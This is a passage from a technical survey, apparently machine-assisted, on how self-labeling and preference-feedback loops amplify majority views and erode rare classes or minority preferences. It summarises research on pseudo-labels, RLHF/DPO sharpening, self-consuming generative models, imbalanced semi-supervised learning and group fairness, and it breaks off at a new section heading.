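Taori and Hashimoto (2022) analyzed the effect of such systematic errors in *Data Feedback Loops*. A developer starts with human-labeled data. Each round, the developer adds m examples with new human labels and k examples labeled by the current model, then retrains the model on all the data accumulated so far. Taori and Hashimoto track one statistic that might become biased, such as the share of comparisons on which the model picks the brief answer.

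Their central condition, "consistent calibration", requires the statistic in a model's labels to be, on average, within some error δ of the statistic in the data it learned from. Calibration usually concerns a model's predicted probabilities, but this condition concerns the labels it issues. A labeler that correctly assigns A a probability of 70% but always issues the label A has an error of 30 points, while one that draws its labels in proportion to those probabilities has an error of zero.

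If δ does not grow as the dataset does, the total bias after any number of rounds is at most

δ × (m + k) / m

The limit is 2δ when half of each new batch has human labels and 5δ when a fifth does. The bias can therefore stay bounded forever, as long as some human labels keep arriving.

Many preference loops collect no new human labels after the seed set. Then m is zero and this limit is infinite, but a longer version of the formula gives a finite limit for any fixed number of rounds. If a developer starts with 1,000 human labels and adds 19,000 pseudo-labels per round, the limit is 1.95δ after one round, 2.8δ after three and 3.9δ after ten, and it continues to rise slowly. A labeling error of 2 points could thus become 5.5 points in three rounds. The proof assumes that the inputs always come from the same distribution, but a confidence threshold violates that assumption because it removes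 contested comparisons from the pool.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on three tasks:

- **Classifying images.** Half of the pictures showed dogs, and the rest were spread over nine other classes. After 90 rounds in which models supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of dog predictions had risen by only 0.8%. Accuracy improved by 1.6% over the same period.
- **Labeling people in photographs.** On activities where about 70% of the labels were female, the first model predicted female 90% of the time. After 16 rounds with 80% model labels the figure was 97%, and with 50% model labels it was 95%. Activities with mostly male labels moved the other way.
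- **Completing sentences.** The measure was how many quotation marks a small language model, GPT-2, produced, as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most probable text.

In the photograph experiment, the male share fell from 30% to 10% before any feedback. Sixteen rounds of feedback then reduced it to 3%. Most of the loss came from the first model, and more human labels in later rounds made little difference.

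The dog classifiers issued hard labels and still preserved the shares almost exactly. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to the classifiers fitting their training data perfectly. When such a classifier can't tell two answers apart, it tends to give different answers to different examples, in roughly the same proportions as in its training data, so its hard labels behave like random draws. Hard labels therefore don't always cause the near-total loss of B, which follows from assuming that the labeler gives the same 70% on every comparison.

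A developer could try to make a language model behave this way by training it longer. When Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2 for five times as many passes, the final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. But the model's perplexity on new text, a measure of how badly it predicts each word, rose from 32 to 599. Taori and Hashimoto also point out that it's unclear whether language models share the classifiers' tendency, since developers often stop training language models well before they fit the data perfectly. The tendency would need to be tested in a reward model before anyone could count on it to protect minority judgments.

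### Rare classes in a solvable model

The arithmetic so far has mostly covered comparisons that look alike to the labeler. In *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, Takahashi (2022) studied the case where a labeler can learn to recognize a rare kind of example. A linear classifier has to separate two clouds of points, one smaller than the other. After the first round it learns only from pseudo-labels on fresh batches of data, so there is no anchoring. Takahashi calculated the results for very large datasets with a method from statistical physics that usually gives correct answers but isn't fully rigorous.

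When self-training ran for only a few rounds, the classifier improved most with large updates on fairly hard labels, with the uncertain ones discarded. With many rounds, small updates on soft labels worked better because the classifier could gather information from each batch while adding almost no noise. When the two clouds of data points were the same size, the result was nearly as good as training on true labels.

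When one cloud had far fewer examples, ordinary self-training still beat the first classifier but fell well short of training on true labels. A linear classifier multiplies each example's features by weights and adds a constant, the bias term, which allows for one class being more common than the other. Over many rounds the weights grew too large relative to the constant, which moved the boundary between the classes toward the midpoint between the clouds, where it would belong if the classes were equally common. By itself, that shift makes the classifier predict the rare class too often, so poor performance on imbalanced data doesn't always mean that the rare class is disappearing.

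Takahashi proposed two fixes:

- **Gradual hardening.** The labels are soft in early rounds and become harder as training continues.
- **A fixed bias term.** The constant keeps the value it had in the first classifier.

With both fixes, self-training came close to the accuracy of training on true labels, even when the classes were strongly imbalanced. The second fix makes the final model depend on the seed set by design. If the seed set happens to contain too few examples of the rare class, the constant will be wrong and won't be corrected later.

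Each point in Takahashi's model has one true label, so his results apply to rare judgments on which informed people agree, not to minority judgments.

### Which effect matters when

The table compares the effects for a view with a 30% share, a seed set of 1,000 labels, and three rounds of 19,000 pseudo-labels each. As before, the comparisons contain no information about which answer a particular person would choose. The figures for chance are typical deviations, and the figure for calibration error is an upper limit.

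| Source of change | Effect on the 30% share |
|---|---|
| Hard labels, with anchoring | Falls to 1.5% |
| Sampled labels with a calibration error of 2 points | Up to 5.5 points, up or down |
| Chance in the seed set | About 1.4 points, up or down |
| Drift, without anchoring | About 0.6 points, up or down |
| Reali and Griffiths's prior, with α at 2 and no anchoring | Rises by less than 0.01 points |

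In a short loop on this scale, the choice between hard and soft labels matters most. If the developer uses soft or sampled labels, the labeler's systematic errors matter next, followed by luck in the seed set. Drift and the prior become important only without anchoring, and only when there are hundreds of rounds or very few labels on a subject. Anchoring protects against both, but it also preserves chance errors in the first sample.

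The order is different for a very rare judgment. If the seed set contains no example of it, anchoring cannot preserve it, and soft labels can only spread what the labeler already predicts. Whether the judgment survives then depends on the labeler's earlier training, unless someone collects more judgments of that kind.

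## Theory of loops in which the model also writes the responses

In the loops described so far, the developer already had the responses, and the model only labeled them. In many pipelines, the model also writes the responses. The developer samples several responses to each prompt, a labeler picks the best one, and the model learns from the picks before it writes the next batch. This adds a second way for a view to disappear, because the labeler can't judge responses that express it if the model has stopped writing them.

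Suppose a model answers cooking questions thoroughly 99% of the time and briefly 1% of the time. If the developer samples two responses for each of 19,000 prompts, only about 376 pairs contain one answer of each kind. Nearly all the others contain two thorough answers, so even a perfect labeler cannot express a preference for brevity by choosing between them. Sampling more responses helps slowly, since 53% of prompts still get no brief answer with 64 responses each.

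The model's writing habits also affect the scores of the responses it does produce. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Bradley-Terry reward model, given enough data and flexibility, ranks responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn competitor, which voting theorists call the Borda rule. Here the model writes the competitors, so producing several versions of one answer can change which response ranks first.

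For example, 60% of people may prefer a thorough answer, A, to a brief one, B. The model also writes C, a clumsier version of B that everyone likes less. A gets 60% against both B and C. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so its average is 70% and it now ranks first. Clumsy copies of A would have increased A's lead. Near-duplicates can therefore help or hurt a minority. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of near-duplicates may reflect how the developer sampled and filtered responses as much as what people want. If the developer first reduces each comparison to its majority label, A beats both B and C and stays first.

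### How optimization sharpens a majority

Once the reward model has its scores, the developer optimizes the language model against them. An earlier example showed that this can turn a 70 to 30 split into one response in 4,800 for the minority. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the general rule. If a share p of people prefers A, the reward gap is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the formula behind DPO divides that gap by β. With a reference model that writes A and B equally often, this gives

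odds of A over B = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

A 60 to 40 split between A and B has odds of 1.5 to 1. When β is 0.1, the optimized odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model writes A 98% of the time. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, even a 51 to 49 split becomes 98 to 2.

In a loop, this model writes the next batch of responses, and only about 3% of the new pairs contain both A and B. If the optimized model also becomes the next reference model and the rewards stay the same, a second round multiplies the odds by 58 again, to more than 3,300 to 1.

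These figures describe the optimum, so a developer who stops training early will see a milder effect. Sharpening can also be useful. Slocum and colleagues note that annotators disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and suggest that a lot of this disagreement was random noise, which sharpening would remove much as a majority vote does. But error explained only a modest part of the disagreement in the datasets that Xu and colleagues discuss.

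The penalty for drifting from the reference model favors both responses that the reference model would write and variety. In standard training, β sets the strength of both parts. Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives variety its own weight. If that weight is 1 and the reference model is neutral, a 60 to 40 split in preferences stays 60 to 40 in the model's responses. But in their experiments, quality fell when the weight was high, and a setting between the standard one and full proportionality worked best.

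### When the reference model outweighs people's preferences

Real reference models are rarely neutral. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimized model's probability for each of two answers is proportional to the reference model's probability times the probability implied by the rewards. When β is 1, the probability implied by the rewards equals people's preferences.

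Suppose that 70% of people prefer A, but the reference model writes B 99% of the time. The odds of B over A are then 99 times 30/70, or about 42 to 1, so the optimized model writes the less popular answer 98% of the time. This happens even if every label is correct and the reward model is perfect. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference model assigns an answer zero probability, and no reward can make the optimized model write it.

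The table applies the formula to three reference models. In every case, 30% of people prefer B.

| Reference model's share for B | B's share with β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 15.5% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0002% |
| 99% | 97.7% | 94.8% | 2.0% |

A small β lets the majority's preference outweigh the reference model's tendencies but nearly eliminates the minority's. With β at 1, the responses preserve the split in people's preferences only if the reference model is neutral. If the reference model seldom writes B, as in the middle row, no value of β raises B's share above 1%.

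Xiao and colleagues tested how strongly reference models favor one response over another by having two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write two responses to each prompt. The reference model's relative probability for one response over the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's probabilities were more evenly spread. The researchers suspect length is one reason, since each extra word lowers a response's probability. If every word has a 50% chance, ten more words make a response about 1,000 times less likely.

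However, this test compares exact wordings. A brief answer can be worded in thousands of ways, and the model's chance of answering briefly is the sum of all their probabilities. The probabilities of whole viewpoints could therefore be much more balanced than those of pairs of individual responses.

Xiao and colleagues then proved that only one penalty makes the optimized model match the reward model's probabilities exactly, apart from terms that don't affect the result. This penalty is the negative logarithm of the model's own probability for the response, and it doesn't depend on the reference model. Its average is the entropy, a standard measure of variety.

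In practice, this penalty made OPT-1.3B produce garbled text, with a perplexity of 2,344 compared with about 7 under standard training. Most possible strings of words are meaningless, and without a reference model little prevents the system from producing them. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the new penalty only to responses whose probability under the reference model passes a threshold, and use the ordinary penalty for the rest.

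With β at 1 and the best threshold, the divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's (where zero is a perfect match) fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.17 to 0.89 for OPT-1.3B. But the responses became more than twice as long and their entropy fell, so a closer match didn't mean more varied output. The threshold is also a problem for minority views, because a response that the reference model seldom writes falls below it and keeps its original disadvantage.

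Soft Preference Learning instead weakens the reference model's influence on every response. With a variety weight of 1 and a reference weight of 0.1, its formula gives B 21% when the reference model writes B 1% of the time and 40% when it writes B 99% of the time. Both results are much closer to 30% than those in the table's last two rows. Neither method requires knowing which people prefer B, but both depend on a reward model that accurately reflects the 30%.

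### Retraining on the responses people pick

A loop can have the same effect without a reward model or an explicit penalty. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when people choose among a model's outputs and the next model trains on the outputs they chose. For instance, the image generator Midjourney shows a user four versions of a picture, and the dataset JourneyDB collects the ones users chose to enlarge.

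Ferbach and colleagues analyzed a loop in which the model writes K candidates, someone picks one, and the next model is trained on the picks. They assume that the next model reproduces the distribution of the picks exactly, and that a single reward function determines the probability of each pick through the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to K options. They proved that the average reward rises every round and that the variance of the reward shrinks to zero. If the first model has some chance of producing outputs with the highest reward, the loop converges to those outputs alone, in the same relative proportions as in the first model.

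When K is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r) and rescales the probabilities to total 100%. Running t rounds is equivalent to optimizing once with β = 1/t, so ten rounds match a β of 0.1. If the first model writes two answers equally often, ten rounds turn a 60 to 40 preference between them into 98 to 2.

With two candidates, the loss is slower. If the model writes A with probability a, a pair contains two As with probability a² and one of each with probability 2a(1 − a). A always wins the first kind of pair and wins the second kind with probability p, so its next share is

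a² + 2a(1 − a)p

With p at 60%, A's share rises from 50% to 55%, then 60%, then 65%, and reaches 89% after ten rounds.

B's share shrinks in this loop because each round leaves fewer Bs to choose from, and A's advantage then applies again to the smaller number. Hard labels don't cause the decline, since the picks follow people's 60 to 40 preference exactly. In a fixed pool of comparisons, labels drawn in those proportions would keep B at 40%.

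Adding human-written responses to every round can stop the decline. Suppose 60% of these responses are A and 40% are B, and people compare two candidates at a time. By the same arithmetic, the split settles at 75% A and 25% B if human-written responses make up a fifth of the training data, and at about 65% A and 35% B if they make up half. B survives in both cases, but with less than its 40% share of the human-written responses. Ferbach and colleagues likewise proved that with such a mixture the average reward stays above its starting level, so the model doesn't simply return to the human data.

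*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the theory to people who disagree. It treats each person's taste as a random deviation from one shared reward. Without outside data, the loop still concentrates on the outputs with the highest average utility. The deviations for different candidates are independent, so nobody in the model consistently likes brief answers, for example. We can therefore learn little from the theory about a minority with stable preferences.

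Zhao and colleagues also found that the loop without outside data is unstable. If A and B have equal rewards, both survive, but the slightest advantage for A eventually eliminates B. A small error in the rewards can therefore decide the outcome. Their guarantee of a single, stable result requires the share of outside data to exceed 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of candidates. That threshold is half the data with two candidates and three quarters with four. The condition is sufficient, but smaller shares may also work.

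In an image experiment in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), selection by one reward function made a model produce more and more airplanes, the class with the highest reward. Mixing in real pictures brought the output closer to the original proportions, but a small amount didn't protect against deliberately misleading picks. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) considers people whose preferences change along with the model. Even their new judgments may then no longer represent their original preferences.

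### Selection by several reward functions

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, replaced the shared reward with two competing ones. Each pick uses the first reward function with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. They proved that the loop can settle into a stable mixture of both groups' favorite responses, without any outside data, under four main conditions:

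- **Presence at the start.** The first model must give some probability to both groups' favorites.
- **A large pool.** The main proofs assume a very large number of candidates for each pick.
- **No other winners.** Responses that are neither group's favorites must lose ground every round. A compromise that both groups like fairly well could violate this.
- **Distinct tastes.** Each reward function must score the other group's favorites much lower than its own.

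The fourth condition determines how closely the mixture follows q. Falahati and colleagues measure the overlap between the groups' tastes with a leakage factor, which is zero when there is no overlap. If q is 30% and leakage is 0.1 in both directions, the first group's share ends up between 22% and 33%. If leakage is 0.3 or more, the lower limit is zero and the theory no longer guarantees that the first group's preferences survive. As leakage approaches zero, the share approaches q. A split at q is also a weighted Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two groups' gains after weighting each by its group's influence.

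Whether a minority's taste survives depends on the number of candidates in the pool. Suppose tastes don't overlap, and each person picks their favorite kind of response whenever the pool contains one. Under the exact update rule, if a group makes 30% of the picks, its favorite kind disappears with two or three candidates, settles at 12% of responses with four, and settles at 29% with ten. A kind that has become rare can grow back only if the group's share of the picks times the number of candidates is greater than 1, so a group that makes 1% of the picks would need more than 100 candidates per pick.

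With two candidates, the formula is the same as for a single reward. B disappears at the same rate whether 60% of people always want A or everyone mildly prefers A. Standard preference comparisons have only two responses, so collecting them from a mixed population isn't enough to produce the stable mixture.

When several groups choose among enough candidates, their choices can undo some of the reference model's bias, but they cannot restore a kind of answer that the model never produces. If 30% of the people choosing want brief answers and each sees ten candidates, brief answers can grow from 1% of the model's output to 28% in five rounds.

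The experiments were less encouraging for small groups. Falahati and colleagues retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, using two rewards that favored different classes. When the rewards had equal influence, the entropy of the output's classes was 1.10. When one reward had 30% of the influence, entropy fell to 0.04, which means nearly all the output was in one class. In the ideal case, the share favored by that reward would have approached 30%, and a 70 to 30 split between two classes has an entropy of 0.61. Leakage, a limited pool or imperfect retraining could each contribute to such a gap. In a simpler simulation of two groups with similar tastes, the output moved toward a compromise and both groups lost their separate favorites.

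If people pick the responses themselves, nobody needs to know a small group's reward function in advance. The group only has to take part in proportion to its size. If a model picks the responses, the developer needs a separate reward function for each group and must decide how much influence each should have. That requires seed judgments sorted by who made them. A single reward model trained on everyone's labels can't serve both purposes.

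### Models that train on each other's output

A group could also curate a model of its own, but that model may still learn from other models' text or images. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyzed two models that train on real data, each other's output and responses picked by people. They asked how a model's average reward, as judged by its own users, changes when its developer adds more curated data.

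The formula starts with the direction in which the curated data push the model, then adjusts it for feedback, in which a change in one model affects the other and that effect returns to the first. In one example, curated captions raise a trait that users want by 1 unit and lower another trait by 1 unit. Through feedback from an image model, the drop in the second trait lowers the first by 1.5 units. The trait that users want therefore falls by half a unit overall, even though the curated data pushed the model in a helpful direction.

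The formula applies when the two models converge. The proofs assume smooth loss functions with a single minimum, and either enough real data in each round or weak enough dependence between the models. The caption example doesn't meet these conditions, because with full retraining one combination of the traits would overshoot by a factor of 1.6 every round. The example illustrates the reversal, but the loop it describes wouldn't reach that result.

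An experiment did find a reversal in models that had converged. Zhang and colleagues trained two image generators, one for users who liked warm colors and one for users who liked cool ones. Half of the training pictures were real and half were curated. Adding 2,000 curated pictures for the warm model raised its reward when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. When that share was higher, the same addition lowered the reward, because more of the data reflected the opposite preference.

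A small community that selects good responses for its own model could face the same problem if most of the other data come from a model built for the majority. The community wouldn't need to write down its reward function to make the selections. But to predict whether the selections will help, the developer of the community's model would need a way to measure that reward and information about how each model responds to the other's data.

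## Classifier experiments on rare classes and poorly predicted groups

Classification tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph, allow the most exact tests of self-labeling. Researchers take a dataset with a true label for every example, hide most of the labels, train a model on the remaining labeled examples, and compare its pseudo-labels with the hidden ones. They can then count what each class gains and loses. A rare class has few examples, but each has a right answer, so the class resembles a rare judgment, such as one about burial customs, more than a minority judgment.

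### Few but accurate labels for rare classes

In *CReST*, Wei, Sohn and colleagues (2021) removed pictures from CIFAR-10 until the most common of its ten classes had 100 times as many as the rarest. They hid 90% of the labels, which left 500 labeled pictures of the most common class and five of the rarest. They trained a classifier with FixMatch, a widely used method in which the model predicts a label for a slightly altered copy of each unlabeled picture. If the prediction passes a confidence threshold, the model learns to give the same label to a heavily altered copy.

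The classifier recognized 98.5% of the pictures in the most common class and 8.4% of those in the rarest (its recall). It seldom used the label for the rarest class, but 97.7% of those uses were correct (its precision). Three other methods produced the same pattern.

These figures come from a test set with 1,000 pictures of each class, so the classifier used the rarest label correctly 84 times and wrongly about twice. The pool had 45 pictures of that class and about 11,000 others. If the error rates were the same in the pool, the classifier would use the label correctly about four times and wrongly two or three times, for a precision of roughly 60%. A balanced test can therefore make rare pseudo-labels look more reliable than they are in the pool.

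CReST uses the difference between precision and recall to decide which pseudo-labels to keep:

1. Train a classifier with FixMatch on the labeled pictures and the pool.
2. Use it to label every picture in the pool.
3. Rank the classes from most to least common in the human-labeled data, and keep a different share of the pseudo-labels for each class, starting with the most confident ones.
4. Add these to the original labeled set, retrain, and repeat.

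If there are L classes and N₁ is the number of human labels for the most common one, the share kept for the class ranked l is

(N_(L+1−l) / N₁)^α

The numerator is the size of the class equally far from the other end of the ranking. For the rarest class, that is the size of the most common class, so the method keeps all of the rarest class's pseudo-labels. With α at 1/3, it keeps 22% of the most common class's pseudo-labels.

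A variant, CReST+, also rescales the model's probabilities. If a class makes up 1% of the human labels but 0.2% of the model's predictions, CReST+ multiplies that class's probability by five, then scales all the probabilities to total 100%. In later rounds, it targets a more even class distribution than that of the human labels. The table shows recall in percent from one set of runs.

| Class | FixMatch | CReST | CReST+ |
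|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 98.7 | 97.7 | 93.8 |
| Second rarest | 8.9 | 47.0 | 60.3 |
| Rarest | 7.2 | 47.9 | 70.8 |
| Average of all ten | 64.9 | 75.0 | 79.6 |

The rare classes gained far more than the common ones lost. On a larger dataset with 127 classes of naturally unequal size, average recall rose from 65.8% with FixMatch to 73.7% with CReST+. A model trained with all the true labels reached 75.8%.

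Keeping every pseudo-label brought no improvement across repeated rounds. Setting α to 1 made the correction too strong. Recall for the rarest class rose from 55% to 71% after the tenth round, but seven of the other nine classes got worse and average accuracy fell by 3 points.

Precision isn't always high for rare classes, however. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Adaptive Self-Training for Relation Extraction with Incompletely Annotated Training Data*, trained models to find relations between people, places and other things in a document. Annotators had missed more than half of the relations in the training data. For some of the 96 kinds of relation, the first model's precision and recall were both zero, so extra pseudo-labels for them would have added only mistakes.

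Tan and colleagues therefore set the share of pseudo-labels to keep by measured performance:

(precision × (1 − recall))^β

With β at 1, a class with 90% precision and 20% recall keeps 72% of its pseudo-labels, and a class with zero precision keeps none. Selecting labels this way raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 40.5 to 58.1 on the less common relations. CReST reached 56.3 and ordinary self-training 55.6, so ordinary self-training also helped rare classes a lot. But its overall performance began to fall after the second round, as wrong labels accumulated. The researchers could calculate precision and recall and choose the best round only because they had 500 carefully labeled documents to check against.

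### Unbalanced labels from balanced data

Pseudo-labels can become unbalanced even when every class has the same number of human labels, and correcting for class size then has no effect. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found this imbalance in *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* when they ran FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with four labels per class and an equal number of unlabeled pictures in each class. The model strongly favored some classes throughout training. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, assigned more than 3,500 pictures, about three times the true number, to one of 1,000 classes in another balanced collection.

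Much of the imbalance came from classes that look alike. For example, FixMatch often labeled ships as planes, so planes got too many labels and ships too few. The classes that CLIP predicted least often also tended to look very similar to other classes. According to Wang, Wu and colleagues, a model almost never corrects such mistakes by itself, because retraining makes it more confident in them. Yarowsky's word classifier, by contrast, corrected most of its early errors.

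Their remedy, DebiasPL, keeps a running average of the probability that the model gives each class, and lowers the scores of classes with a high average:

corrected score = score − λ × log(average probability)

With λ at 0.5, the method halves the odds of a class that averages 20% relative to a class that averages 5%. It also changes the training loss to separate easily confused classes more widely. Neither step requires the developer to know how common each class really is.

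With 40 human labels in total, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.1% with FixMatch and 94.6% with DebiasPL. The CLIP results show more directly how much a labeler's bias can matter. CLIP alone classified 59.6% of the pictures correctly. Ordinary self-labeling with FixMatch reduced this to 55.7%, while self-labeling with DebiasPL raised it to 68.3%.

For preference data, this means collecting equal numbers of judgments on every subject doesn't guarantee balanced pseudo-labels. A labeler could still mistake burial questions for ordinary ones. Raising the confidence threshold may not help either, because it made CLIP's labels even less balanced in some cases.

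### When the pool differs from the seed set

CReST assumes that classes are about as common in the unlabeled pool as in the labeled data. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning with Bias Adaptive Classifier*, tested what happens when this is false. Their labeled set had 1,500 pictures of the most common class and 15 of the rarest. In one test, they reversed the order of class sizes in the pool, which had 30 pictures of the first class and 3,000 of the second.

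They reported both the ordinary average of recall across the ten classes and the geometric mean, which drops sharply if even one class has very low recall. For example, if nine classes have 90% recall and one has 1%, the ordinary average is 81% but the geometric mean is 57%. Each table cell gives the ordinary average first and the geometric mean second.

| Training method | Pool with the same imbalance | Pool with equal classes | Pool with the order reversed |
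|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 58.8 / 51.0 | 58.8 / 51.0 | 58.8 / 51.0 |
| FixMatch | 71.5 / 66.8 | 68.9 / 42.8 | 65.5 / 26.0 |
| L2AC | 82.1 / 81.5 | 89.5 / 89.2 | 82.2 / 81.7 |

With the reversed pool, FixMatch raised average recall by almost 7 points but halved the geometric mean. Self-labeling therefore made at least one class much harder to recognize, which the average alone does not show. In a related test, the labeled set and pool together contained equal numbers of each class. FixMatch recognized the two classes rarest in the labeled set less often than a model trained on the human labels alone.

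More unlabeled examples of a rare class can thus make the problem worse, because the first model mislabels most of them as common classes. The L2AC method from Wang, Jia and colleagues attaches a small extra network to the classifier during training to absorb the bias in the pseudo-labels. The developer removes this network after training. So that the classifier works well without it, the method tunes the extra network on small batches of human-labeled pictures with equal numbers from each class.

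Such a mismatch could easily happen with preferences. A company might hire annotators from a few countries to write and judge the seed comparisons, then fill the pool with questions from users worldwide. L2AC's success suggests that even 15 reliable labels on a rare subject can help if the training method gives them enough weight, although a picture of a truck is probably easier to recognize than a question that calls for unusual local knowledge.

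A seed set can also be unrepresentative within each class, for example if nearly every labeled dog is a spaniel. Tepeli and Gonçalves (2024), in *DCAST*, deliberately created this problem in 11 datasets. They usually selected 30 labeled examples per class and drew 90% of them from one cluster of similar examples. They compared self-training with training on the skewed seed set alone, using 30 random splits of the data.

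The harm from a skewed seed set depended on the type of model. With neural networks, ordinary self-training made accuracy significantly worse on 10 of the 11 datasets. It kept adding the examples the model was most confident about, which tended to resemble the seed examples. With random forests and logistic regression, self-training made no significant difference on most datasets.

For each class, DCAST collects a large group of confident pseudo-labels, sorts them into clusters, and keeps the most confident one from each cluster. On all 11 datasets, neural networks trained this way with a moderate number of candidates beat those trained only on the seed set. This is good evidence that later rounds can repair some of the damage from an unlucky first sample if the pool contains what the seed set lacks and the developer selects for variety as well as confidence.

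Researchers are still working on data with a few common classes and many rare ones. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) divides existing methods into those that correct pseudo-labels and those that change the model or training strategy, such as by training several specialist classifiers for different possible pools. *LoFT* (2025) reports that overconfidence persists, especially for rare classes, and starts from large pretrained models because their probabilities are better calibrated. *Keep It on a Leash* (2025) is about controlling which pseudo-labels enter training, and *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) examines corrections to the class scores.

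### Who gains from self-labeling

A class or group may do badly for reasons other than rarity. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, argue that the main factor is how well the first model predicts a group. Retraining helps when those predictions are good, because most of the group's pseudo-labels are then right, but when they are poor it teaches the model its own mistakes.

Their theory gives an upper limit on the error rate after one round:

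error ≤ η × (N_U / N) + P(Ỹ ≠ Ỹ*) + √(2 ln(4/δ) / N)

The first term is the first model's error rate, η, times N_U/N, where N_U is the number of pseudo-labeled examples and N is the total number of training examples. The next term measures the uncertainty of the pseudo-labels as the probability that a label Ỹ, drawn from the model's probabilities, differs from the most probable label, Ỹ*, so it is zero for hard labels. The last term allows for limited data and shrinks as N grows. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

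Suppose a group has 100 human labels and 1,900 hard pseudo-labels, every example has one right answer, and δ is 5%. Training on the human labels alone then gives an upper limit of 29.6% on the error rate. If the first model is wrong 10% of the time, self-labeling lowers the limit to 16.1%, of which 9.5 points come from wrong pseudo-labels and 6.6 from limited data. If the first model is wrong 25% of the time, self-labeling raises the limit slightly, to 30.4%. Actual error rates may be well below these limits, so the comparison shows only when harm is possible. Zhu and colleagues describe a single round of self-labeling as a worst case, since relabeling during training can correct some mistakes.

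To measure the effect in practice, they propose the benefit ratio:

(accuracy after self-labeling − accuracy before) / (accuracy with all true labels − accuracy before)

If self-labeling raises a group's accuracy from 60% to 75%, and full human labeling would have raised it to 80%, the group's benefit ratio is 0.75. If self-labeling lowers another group's accuracy from 50% to 47%, and full labeling would have raised it to 80%, that group's ratio is −0.1. Zhu and colleagues call self-labeling fair if every group has the same ratio. That standard still allows large differences in accuracy. For example, a group that goes from 90% to 95% when full labeling would give 100% has the same ratio as one that goes from 40% to 60% when full labeling would give 80%.

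### Images and toxic comments

Zhu and colleagues first tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with 25 labels per class. Accuracy on automobiles, which the first model already recognized well, kept improving, while accuracy on dogs stayed low. When they gave five classes 25 labels each and the other five, including dogs, only 12, accuracy on dogs fell. With 20 and 10 labels instead, two classes got worse under one self-labeling method and four under another. But some classes that started with accuracy below 30% improved.

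In another experiment, the researchers trained models to sort pictures into 20 broad categories, such as trees, and then measured accuracy separately for the five narrower kinds within each category, which the labels did not distinguish. All 100 kinds had the same number of pictures, yet some had negative benefit ratios. Increasing the number of human labels from 5 to 40 per kind raised the average benefit ratio from 49% to 66% and reduced the standard deviation, a measure of how much the kinds differed, from 33 to 17 percentage points.

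The experiment with the most direct social relevance used Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity and for the identities they mention. Zhu and colleagues divided the comments into eight groups, one toxic and one non-toxic for each of four racial or ethnic identities. The table gives each group's benefit ratio in percent, first with 400 labels drawn from the original, unbalanced data and then after balancing the labels and the pool and adding more labels.

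| Identity mentioned | Toxic, original | Non-toxic, original | Toxic, balanced with more labels | Non-toxic, balanced with more labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 24.7 | 27.3 | 13.0 | 3.9 |
| Black | 21.8 | −8.3 | 25.0 | 10.7 |
| Latin | 28.2 | −13.8 | 7.7 | 16.7 |
| White | −9.6 | 29.5 | 24.0 | 20.0 |

Three of the eight groups lost accuracy in the original setting, and none did after the changes. The standard deviation across groups fell from 19.28 to 7.64. The main table lists 800 labels for the second setting, but an appendix gives the same average and standard deviation for 1,200 labels, so the amount of extra labeling is uncertain.

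The smallest group, toxic comments that mentioned Latin identity, had one of the largest gains in accuracy, although the original data contained only 282 of them. The largest group, toxic comments that mentioned white identity, had 3,254 examples and lost accuracy. A developer who protected only the smallest groups would therefore have missed one of the three groups that self-labeling harmed.

In the table, accuracy on comments mentioning Black or Latin identity improved for toxic comments and fell for non-toxic ones, while the reverse happened for comments mentioning white identity. A possible explanation is that self-labeling strengthened an early tendency to label comments mentioning Black or Latin identity as toxic and those mentioning white identity as harmless. If so, a moderation system would wrongly flag more harmless comments about Black and Latin people, even as average accuracy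 improved.

The individual ratios are uncertain, though, because Zhu and colleagues tested on only about 142 comments per group, a tenth of the 1,419 in the balanced data. If full labeling would raise a group's accuracy by 20 points, classifying one more comment correctly changes the benefit ratio by about 3.5 points. The more reliable evidence is that classes and groups with higher initial accuracy tended to benefit more across several image and text datasets.

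Balancing also made the benefits more equal but not much larger. The average ratio rose from 12.5% to 15.1%, and some groups that had gained a lot now gained little. Balancing the human labels alone left two groups with negative ratios, and also balancing the pool left one. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can't normally balance the pool this way, because that requires the labels the pool lacks.

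### Pseudo-labels that narrow gaps

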